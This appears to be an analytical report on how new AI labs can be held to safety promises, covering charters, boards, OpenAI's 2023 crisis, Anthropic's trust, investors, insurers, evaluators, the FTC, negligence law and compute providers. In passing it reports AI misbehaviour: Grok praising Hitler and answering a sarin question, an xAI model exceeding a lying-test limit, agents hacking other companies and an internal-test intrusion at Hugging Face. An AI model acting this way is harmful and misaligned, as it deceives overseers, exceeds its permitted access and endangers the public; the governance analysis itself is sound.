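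Releasing a model also lets outsiders find its faults. The public saw Grok praise Hitler, and outsiders noticed that it searched for Musk's opinions and answered the question about sarin. Safe Superintelligence has no comparable list of failures, but nobody outside the company has been able to look for any, so its clean record is not a good reason to trust it more than xAI.

Promises can depend on other events instead, such as the start of a large training run or a high score on an internal test. In March 2025, seven of the twelve policies METR compared, including Magic's, had conditions for halting development. Promises can also follow a fixed timetable. xAI's latest framework commits the company to a yearly assessment whether or not it releases anything. But if a lab with no products skipped its assessment, probably only its own staff, directors and investors could find out.

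## Can a new lab's charter and board bind its founders?

If directors learn that their lab has skipped a safety assessment, their power to act depends on the company's charter, which sets out its purpose and voting rights. A charter can bind founders only if somebody else can enforce it and the founders cannot vote that power away. Even such a charter may fail, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when it dismissed Altman and nearly all the staff sided with him.

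### Five ways to arrange control

A founder can put a non-profit in charge of the company. A non-profit has no owners, and its directors must serve its charitable purpose, so they can turn down profits. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that a charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey in much the same way.

A capped-profit company limits what investors can earn. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The cap weakens the motive to pursue enormous profits, but only once the company is close to making them, and it gives nobody power over a model.

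A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its founders can also give a trust special shares with the power to elect some of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake, so they can choose directors without thinking about the share price.

Super-voting shares work the other way, because they protect founders from being outvoted. If each founder's share carries k votes and every other share carries one, the founders have a majority once they own more than

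1 ÷ (k + 1)

of the company. With 10 votes a share, they need just over 9 per cent of the shares. With 100 votes, they need about 1 per cent.

Whether any of these forms can restrain a founder depends on who can enforce the purpose, who can amend it, what those people know, and whether they can stop a training run or a release.

| Form | Who can enforce the purpose | Who can amend it | What they learn | Power to stop training or release |
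|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit control | The non-profit's directors and the state attorney general | The non-profit's directors, within charity law | Directors can ask for anything; the attorney general mostly depends on what they report | Directors can order a halt or dismiss the managers |
| Capped profit | The non-profit that would receive the surplus | Whoever controls the company, usually with investors' consent | Financial accounts | None |
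| Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board and a majority of the votes | A report at least every two years | Only the board has it |
| Trust that elects directors (Anthropic's version) | The company and some long-standing shareholders | Trustees together with the board or shareholders, or a large majority of shareholders alone | What trustees request, with exceptions | Trustees can only replace directors |
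| Super-voting shares | The founder | The founder | Whatever staff tell the founder | The founder has it, and nobody can overrule a decision to go ahead |

### The Delaware public benefit corporation

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, and its public benefit corporation is the form AI labs talk about most. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter.

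The duty is lenient. Suppose a board reads a worrying test result and releases the model anyway. If the directors were informed and had no personal conflict of interest, a court would uphold the decision unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The same rule protects a board that delays a profitable model for safety. So the form allows directors to put safety first but rarely requires them to.

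People who might be harmed by a release cannot sue over the balance, because directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private lab worth $10 billion, 2 per cent would be $200 million of shares. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* gives $1.5 trillion as the low end of media reports on Anthropic's valuation. At that valuation, 2 per cent would be $30 billion, but after a listing $2 million would be enough. The duty is therefore much harder to enforce while a lab is new and private. Even after a listing, most people with $2 million of shares would probably complain about too much caution rather than too little.

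The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report. Two years is a long time in this industry, where xAI went from its launch to Grok 4 in the same period.

Dropping the status has become easier. The Delaware Code (2017) had a section that required a special vote of two thirds of the shares to leave it. By the 2020 edition, legislators had replaced that section. The ordinary rule for charter changes now applies, so leaving takes a board resolution and a majority of the voting shares, unless the charter requires more. A founder with most of the votes can elect a willing board and end the status without anyone else's consent.

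### The dismissal of Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and when it added a for-profit arm, the non-profit's board stayed in control. The directors had no fiduciary duty to investors and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which they thought made it impossible to supervise him.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many stood to make money from a planned sale of their OpenAI shares. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board, including Helen Toner, who had written about frontier regulation with Fist. An outside law firm later concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

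On paper this was the strongest arrangement any leading lab had. If the directors were right about Altman's candour, it failed partly because the board lacked information. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. It also failed because a lab's staff can quit together, which would leave the board with very little to control. Better communication might have helped, since the directors barely explained their decision to employees. But a new lab is even more vulnerable to a walkout than OpenAI was, because it has no products or customers and most of its value lies in its researchers.

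### The conditions of 2025

OpenAI later proposed to end the non-profit's control. Fortune (2025) reports that former employees and charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. In May 2025 the company agreed to keep the non-profit in charge of a new public benefit corporation. Both attorneys general accepted that version in October 2025, after setting conditions.

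They had this influence because OpenAI began as a non-profit. Delaware's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). No official has that role at a lab founded as an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation.

The most important condition replaces the lenient balancing duty on safety and security issues by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but attends its meetings and receives the same information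 as the directors.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds outside supervision. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change in the company's mission or control. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the non-profit's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

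These terms are much stronger than anything in the Delaware statute, but they have gaps. A right to notice does not include the power to block a decision. The non-profit's directors can give up their special shares, and only two of them have to stay off the company's board, so the rest could be supervising themselves. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, but its explicit power is to halt releases. It is less clear whether it could stop a training run or an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

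Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought the non-profit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The board's dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so. Most of the directors who tried lost their seats, which may have discouraged their successors from trying again.

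### Musk's suit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In February 2024 he sued, alleging that its leaders had "stolen a charity". He asked the court to make OpenAI repay more than $130 billion to its non-profit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI's lawyers replied that his gifts came with no promise that it would stay a non-profit, and that he had pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it.

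After a three-week trial, the jury took about 90 minutes on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that California allows three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jurors thought that by 2021 Musk had known enough to sue. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding.

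The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Mondaq's *AI's Lawsuit of the Century: To Be Continued* (in Chinese) adds that Musk wanted a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal, but the court had not entered one. His antitrust claims were still pending, and the judge had sent the whole case to mediation.

The time limit for suing is a serious problem for anyone hoping that donors will hold a lab to its purpose. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps over several years. A donor who sues at the first step may have little to complain of, but may miss the deadline by waiting to see the full change. The attorneys general won much more from OpenAI in about a year, without a trial.

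### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic chose to be a public benefit corporation and added a trust. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it explained that it added the trust because the corporate form lets directors consider the public but makes them accountable only to shareholders, who can elect, remove and sue them. The Trust consists of five people with no financial stake who hold a special class of shares. At first they could elect one of five directors, and they were due to elect a majority within four years.

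The Trust first appointed Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent, to the board in 2024, followed by Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. By October 2026 it could elect most of the seven-member board. Its original trustees included Matheny, who had asked the Senate for licences in 2023, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Both had left by mid-2024, and two more of the original five have left since. In 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee. These are capable people, but few are known for work on AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

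Anthropic's trustees cannot themselves halt a training run or a release. They can replace directors, who could then order a halt or dismiss the chief executive, but this might take weeks. Anthropic doesn't expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions. The lawyers who designed the Trust describe its other limits in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). Trustees can request information, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. Only the company and certain long-standing shareholders can take the Trust to court for neglecting its purpose.

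A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from 2024, objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so nobody outside could tell whether the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Amazon and Google hold no voting shares and would not count towards that majority. This keeps two powerful investors out of the decision, but it also lets the owners of a smaller part of the company change the Trust. If a change needed 80 per cent of the votes and a quarter of all shares had none (both figures are made up), the owners of 60 per cent of the company could make it.

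The planned stock market listing would shift this power towards the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, provides for a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. The seven co-founders control this share through a separate company, in which each has one vote (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Outside investors could then never form a majority without them. Employees get another class of shares, with votes on a few special matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust protects better against investors than against the founders.

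### xAI and Thinking Machines

xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form, with the aim of a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required a yearly public report on that impact, based on an outsider's assessment, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report based on state records. That month xAI also signed the Seoul commitments, and Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Few people noticed the change for more than a year. In May 2025 Fortune still listed xAI among the public benefit corporations, and one of Musk's lawyers described it that way in court.

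The legal effect may have been small, since the status gave outsiders so little power. But xAI was able to take credit for a public purpose when it was founded, then drop it within about a year without telling the public. Anyone relying on a lab's legal form should check the state register from time to time.

Thinking Machines gave its founder, Mira Murati, unusual power from the start. According to press reports in 2025, her board vote outweighs those of all the other directors combined. The founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 votes each, and Murati can cast those votes too. On those terms, the other directors can advise her but cannot stop her from training or releasing a model. Investors still put in about $2 billion, so they do not always insist on control when they want a particular founder badly enough.

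### Before the first investors arrive

Safety terms cost a lab least when its founders set them before taking outside money. At first the founders own every share and can write what they like into the charter. Later they need the agreement of investors, who may want a lower share price in return. If a term letting outsiders halt a release led investors to pay 5 per cent less for their shares, it would cost the lab $1 million in a $20 million funding round and $100 million in a $2 billion round.

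Anthropic wrote an early version of its Trust into the documents for its first large investment in 2021, two years before the Trust was due to elect anyone. Later investors can press a lab to change its structure. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. After agreeing to keep the non-profit in control, Altman admitted that it might be easier to raise money as a "fully normal company".

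The period when founders can easily accept binding charter and board terms is now very short. Some labs founded since 2024 raised a billion dollars or more in their first round, so founders would have to settle these terms before hiring many people or meeting most of their investors.

Early terms also bind nobody if the founders keep enough votes to remove them, as Musk could at xAI. To make the terms last, the founders have to give a veto to someone else, such as a trust or a non-profit, and require its consent to any change in the purpose or in the veto itself. They may reasonably hesitate, because their first design could be wrong and a bad trustee might be hard to remove. Anthropic phased in its Trust and left ways to amend it for this reason. But that flexibility gives the founders the most freedom in the years when the lab's habits are forming.

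### The case for a founder in control

Some founders may protect safety better than any board would. Directors are usually part-timers who know less about the models than the people building them, and OpenAI's directors could not make their most important decision last. A founder who is chief executive and holds a majority of the votes can cancel a profitable release and keep the job, while a chief executive who answers to investors might be fired for it.

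For this to work, the founder has to care about safety even when it is expensive, and has to hear bad news from the staff. Both are hard to check before the first real test. Musk had warned about AI for years, yet xAI's safety framework lost its numerical limits while he was in charge. If the dismissed engineer Devin Kim is right about xAI, a controlling founder may not even get the safety tests he asks for.

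The main pressure to take risks would also have to come from investors, because votes cannot protect a founder from competitors. Anthropic's leaders gave competition as a reason for dropping their pledge to pause, and they could not have changed what OpenAI or Google did next by holding a majority of the votes.

Finally, Anthropic's plan covers what happens when founders leave. If fewer than three of the seven remain in their voting company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. When it ends, the founders' special share and the employees' shares disappear, and the Trust still elects most of the board. A lab with a single controlling founder needs to decide just as early who gets her votes if she dies, sells the company or takes another job.

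## Who outside a new lab can hold it to its promises?

Investors, employees and the companies that rent out computing power can all put pressure on a lab before it has a product. Pressure from customers, insurers and consumer protection law mostly comes only after the lab starts selling something. The reasons for all this pressure often have little to do with safety. In 2026 the US government even used its buying power against a lab that kept to its own limits.

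### Investors

A founder with most of the votes can ignore her shareholders, but she may still need their money. Investors can pay in instalments and attach a condition to each. If a lab raises $1 billion in four equal parts and must pass an outside safety assessment before each of the last three, failing the first assessment puts $750 million at risk. Investors can also negotiate information rights, which entitle them to regular reports. These reports usually cover finances, but a contract could add test results and serious incidents.

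Such terms are easiest to get when money is scarce. Investors compete for places in a popular lab's funding round, and the one who asks for least may win. A rich lab hardly needs investors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion of it, so no single investor could threaten it by withholding money. Amazon and Google, two of its big investors, also have no votes.

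In November 2023 a few dozen venture capital firms, including General Catalyst, promised to encourage the start-ups they fund to develop AI responsibly, which is much weaker than making it a condition of funding. OpenAI's investors did impose a condition in 2024, reportedly reserving the right to ask for their money back, but it was meant to loosen the non-profit's control. Funding contracts are usually secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them contains a safety condition or check that investors have enforced it.

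Investors also lose money when a lab delays a release. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy stands to lose more from a catastrophe than a venture fund does, but new labs usually get their money from venture funds.

### Insurers

An insurer can refuse to cover a lab, charge it more, require particular safeguards, or insist on testing the model first. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes insurers that effectively audit a model before selling a policy by simulating how often it makes mistakes.

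The policies are small, however. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. If a model caused $20 billion of harm, that would pay for 0.25% of it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest labs would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Anthropic warned its future shareholders that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

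Meanwhile, many insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising harm caused by generative AI. Of the other two, one applies only to advertising claims and the other only to finished products (National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*). By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*).

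Most businesses that buy these policies use AI rather than develop it. A factory that loses its cover for AI may ask its AI supplier for proof of safety, or for a promise to pay if something goes wrong. An exclusion can therefore put indirect pressure on a lab. But an insurer that has excluded AI no longer has a reason to inspect it.

Specialist insurance policies could do more. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose. A lab that replaced its model would have to go back to the insurer, who would then have a regular chance to ask questions.

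A lab with no product has little use for such a policy. It may still want insurance for its directors, who could face personal claims. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has suggested that insurers might sometimes refuse to pay these claims if staff had reported a safety problem internally under the White House accord. This would give directors a reason to fix the problem, but it might also give them a reason to discourage staff from writing it down.

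### Large customers and governments

A large customer can ask to see test results, write safety terms into its contract and leave if the lab breaks them. Two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), so Anthropic would have to take a complaint from either seriously. But customers care mainly about whether a product works for them, and have less reason to worry about a danger to strangers or about a model the lab uses only internally.

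Governments could consider public safety when they buy AI, as Microsoft's president proposed in 2023. In the best-known recent case, the US government instead used its purchasing power against a lab that had set limits on the use of its models. Anthropic refused to let the US military use them for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a "supply-chain risk".

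*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. So a government customer can cause a lab to lose business for keeping its limits. A young company with a single large government contract would find that harder to survive than Anthropic did.

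### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators and government institutes can find dangers that a lab missed or kept quiet about. Their power comes from publishing what they find or refusing to vouch for a model. But they usually need the lab's permission to get access to the model. The testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US government's AI safety institute in August 2024 were voluntary, and so was Britain's arrangement after the Bletchley summit.

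In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that admitting these evaluators is the only part of Amodei's plan for slowing down that Anthropic will carry out without waiting for its competitors.

Embedded evaluators could see internal models months before release and ask why a test had been dropped. This would fix a weakness in the inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI chose which week METR and Redwood Research examined. But the lab still lets the evaluators in and could presumably send them away. Their value will depend on whether they can publish without the lab's approval, whom they can warn in an emergency, and what happens if the lab ends the arrangement early. A new lab could admit evaluators on the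 day it opens, since this requires no product and hardly any money.

Legal scrutiny may also discourage outside evaluators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has included METR in its investigation of AI companies (Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The agency may only want METR's evidence, but a small non-profit may still hesitate to examine the next accident if it expects to need lawyers afterwards.

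### Employees

Employees know more than anyone else about what a lab is doing, and a new lab depends on them. Before joining, a well-known researcher can ask whether the lab will publish a safety framework, and turn the job down if it won't. Employees can also resign, and in a company of 50 people, five resignations remove a tenth of the staff.

OpenAI's employees showed how much power a lab's staff can have in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave. They used that power to bring Altman back rather than to enforce a safety promise, and many had money at stake. Employees who own shares lose out when a lab slows down, just as investors do.

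In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI had threatened in its exit papers to take away departing employees' shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat within days, which suggests that publicity can work quickly when a company needs to keep hiring.

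People still resign in protest, as David Robinson did after leading transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He explained why in The Atlantic. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports Robinson's view that the company had thrived by trial and error and was not taking enough care now that its models were more capable. Robinson wanted several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power plant, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers.

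Resigning can warn the public, but it also removes a careful person from the lab and may leave behind the colleagues who worry least. An employee who stays and reports a problem can do more good, though she risks her job unless the law protects her.

### When a broken promise is deception

General law can turn a voluntary promise into something a court will enforce. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in business. Under the FTC's policy statement of 1983, the agency has to show three things to prove deception:

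1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead people.
2. Customers who behaved reasonably would have been misled.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers chose or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It has used this power for over twenty years against companies that broke promises about privacy and security. In 2020, for example, it accused the video-call company Zoom of telling users that their meetings had end-to-end encryption, which only the participants can unlock, when Zoom itself held the keys. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but had to set up a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years.

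The FTC could treat a lab's safety framework the same way. Suppose it had brought a case over xAI's coding model of August 2025, which broke the company's limit on the MASK test for lying. The claim was specific and the release contradicted it, although xAI said the limit did not apply to coding models. The third point, materiality, would be harder to prove. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but xAI could reply that programmers choose a tool for its speed and price and never read the framework.

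It is legally safer for a lab to change a promise openly than to break it. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, because it rewrote its privacy policy and then shared data it had collected under the old one. The company's mistake was to apply the new policy to people who had relied on the old one. A lab that announces a weaker framework before releasing its next model probably avoids that mistake, so Anthropic's open decision to drop its pause pledge would be hard to attack as deception.

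The remedy is also slow. For a first violation of section 5, the FTC can usually obtain only an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and it can fine the company for breaking that order. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and in 2019 paid $5 billion for violating it. A new lab could reach the frontier in less than those seven years.

A new lab with no customers has nobody to deceive in this sense. It does sell shares, and securities law forbids lying to investors about matters that would affect their decision to invest. But that law protects investors' money, and an investor who wanted the lab to move fast would have little reason to complain.

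### The FTC inquiry and the state lawsuits

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026)). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and on 26 October it required Anthropic executives to testify (Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), in Spanish).

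The FTC can use the marketing materials it requested to check what the companies told customers against their own records. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also said that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do. He thinks the logs show that the systems in recent incidents were following instructions, not acting on their own. That view would make it harder for a lab to blame its model.

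By early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company, and being investigated does not mean that either broke the law. But the investigation has already had some effect, since Anthropic told investors that it could be costly and might force the company to change how it designs its models.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under state consumer protection laws, each in their own state's court. They claim that OpenAI misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing while weakening safeguards to make money (Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*). They want civil penalties and court orders to stop misleading claims (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)). OpenAI says it has built protections for young users and keeps improving them.

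Most of the allegations concern children and vulnerable users of ChatGPT, though some complaints mention AI agents that hacked other companies. If the states win on the claim about testing, a lab's description of its own safety work will carry legal risk in those states. These cases depend on a product that millions of people use. An earlier round of FTC questions about chatbots, in September 2025, reached xAI, then two years old, only because it had a chatbot on the market (Jacobs, in *FTC investigates OpenAI, Meta, Google over potential chatbot harm*).

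### How industry practice affects negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the lab owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her harm. To decide whether a company was careless, American judges sometimes use a formula from a case of 1947 about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution and

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

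By this test, the lab with $1 billion in the earlier example was careless, because it skipped a $50 million precaution that would have reduced expected harm by $100 million. In a real case, nobody would know the probabilities, so a court would look at what other developers do.

Voluntary frameworks can affect even a lab that never signed one. If most leading labs test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons before releasing them, a victim's lawyer can ask why this lab did not. The common practice is evidence of what a careful lab would do, but it doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Labs therefore can't be sure that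 lowering their standards together would protect them from liability.

A lab's own framework can also be evidence against it. Courts are usually reluctant to treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard, because that would penalise companies for aiming higher than the law requires. But if a lab tested a model for a danger, recorded that the model had passed the lab's limit and released it anyway, the lab would have trouble claiming that it could not have foreseen the harm.

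Negligence law has serious limits as a check on a new lab. The victim has to trace her loss to one model, many courts do not award damages for purely financial losses, and a lab with few assets may be unable to pay.

### The advantage of promising nothing

Holding labs to their promises gives them a reason to promise less. If xAI had published no limit for the MASK test, nobody could have accused it of exceeding one. Deception law adds to this incentive, because a regulator can later quote any specific number in a framework, while a court is less likely to find a vague promise misleading. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a new lab to publish nothing, or to write that it "aims to" test its models and "may" delay a release.

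Two legal rules reduce this advantage. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair even if the company never made a promise about it. The agency must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. An appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the FTC could use this power against the hotel group Wyndham, whose weak security had let hackers steal guests' card details. A negligence claim also does not require a promise, since a court can compare a silent lab with its more careful competitors.

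Both rules apply only after something has gone wrong or is about to. To get a specific promise from a lab at the start, someone has to make it a condition of supplying something the lab needs. Besides money and staff, every frontier lab needs chips.

### Compute providers

Most new labs rent their chips from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or from a smaller specialist. The provider can check who the customer is, forbid certain uses in its terms of service, and suspend an account that breaks them. It can also estimate the size of a training run from its own billing records. Suppose that a lab rents 20,000 H100 chips for 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds. At 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent of peak speed, that gives

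20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about twice the EU's threshold. The provider would know this even if the lab had told nobody that it existed. However, it could not easily tell one large training run from hundreds of small experiments, and it normally does not look at customers' data.

Cloud providers do sometimes cut customers off. In September 2025 Microsoft enforced a rule against mass surveillance by ending some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It acted only after The Guardian reported that the military was using Microsoft's cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's files. Cloud contracts with labs are mostly private, so it is hard to know how many contain terms on the safety of frontier models.

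The levers compare as follows.

| Who holds the lever | What they can see | How fast they can act | Does it reach a lab with no product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Accounts, and whatever else the contract provides | At the next payment or funding round | Yes, until the lab has plenty of cash |
| Compute providers | The customer's identity, chips and hours of use | Within hours or days | Yes, if the lab rents its chips |
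| Insurers | What the lab discloses and what their own tests find | When a policy starts or comes up for renewal | Barely, through cover for directors |
| Large customers and governments | The product, and anything the contract requires | When a contract ends, or sooner if they stop buying | No |
| Outside evaluators | The models and records the lab shows them | Within days or months | Yes, if the lab invites them |
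| Employees | Internal models, tests and decisions | Within days | Yes |
| FTC and state attorneys general | Documents they can legally demand | Usually over years | Rarely |
| Victims who sue for negligence | Documents the lab must hand over in court | Over years, after the harm | Only if its model harms someone |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that compute providers should protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and enforce rules when a customer breaks them. This is attractive for a new lab because the provider is there before the first large training run and can act faster than a court. A lab with one supplier also has few alternatives. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it buys computing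 power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others.

The first difficulty is the providers' own interests. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to Mowshowitz, and both companies own part of Anthropic, so both would lose a great deal by suspending it. Google also competes with Anthropic, as does SpaceX through xAI, so either might someday welcome an excuse to suspend it. The FTC examined such partnerships in 2024 for their effect on competition (Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its staff reported in January 2025 that the partnerships could give cloud companies access to a lab's sensitive technical and business information.

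Labs that own their chips, as xAI did a year after its launch, can also escape this control. Few new labs can afford enough chips, but those that can are the most likely to reach the frontier quickly. A lab could instead split a training run among several providers, so that none would see all of it, or move it to a country where providers check their customers less.

The last objection is that a private company would decide whether another company may do lawful research. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, with about a day's notice, because Parler had failed to remove calls for violence. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. Many people thought Amazon was right, but Parler had no independent body to appeal to before it went offline. A lab cut off in the middle of a training run might lose months of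 work, even if the provider turned out to be wrong.

These objections are strongest against letting providers judge safety and weaker against having them keep records, which requires no opinion about whether a model is dangerous. A contract could also require a new lab to publish a safety framework and name an outside evaluator before it rents more than a certain number of chips. The provider would suspend the lab's access only if the evaluator reported a serious breach. Except in an emergency, the lab could appeal to an arbitrator before the suspension took effect. But a provider that introduced such terms alone might lose the customer to a competitor, just as a lab that pauses alone might fall behind.

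## Which laws now reach a new lab, and what is left to promises?

A contract with a compute provider could bind a new lab from its first large training run, while the law mostly applies later. California, New York and Illinois reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which a lab with no product doesn't have. The EU AI Act bases its duties on training compute instead, but it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that a lab only uses internally. Much of what a new lab does before release is therefore up to the lab.

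### One lab, from founding to revenue

Suppose that founders start a lab in January 2027 with $2 billion from investors, offices in all three states and plans to sell in Europe. The lab spends $600 million a year. In October 2027 it begins training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100 chips, which takes

2 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 58 days. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the third day and the American one of 10^26 after about a month. Throughout 2028 only the lab's own staff use the model. The lab releases it in January 2029 and earns $600 million that year.

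| Stage | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding, January 2027 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Large training run, October 2027 | Report serious incidents within 15 days; make no false statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers | Report serious incidents within 72 hours; make no false statements about catastrophic risk | As in New York, and protect whistleblowers | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
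| Internal use, 2028 | No new duty | No new duty | No new duty | Unclear |
| Release, January 2029 | Publish a short report on the model | Same as California | Same as California | Assess and reduce severe risks; protect the model; report serious incidents |
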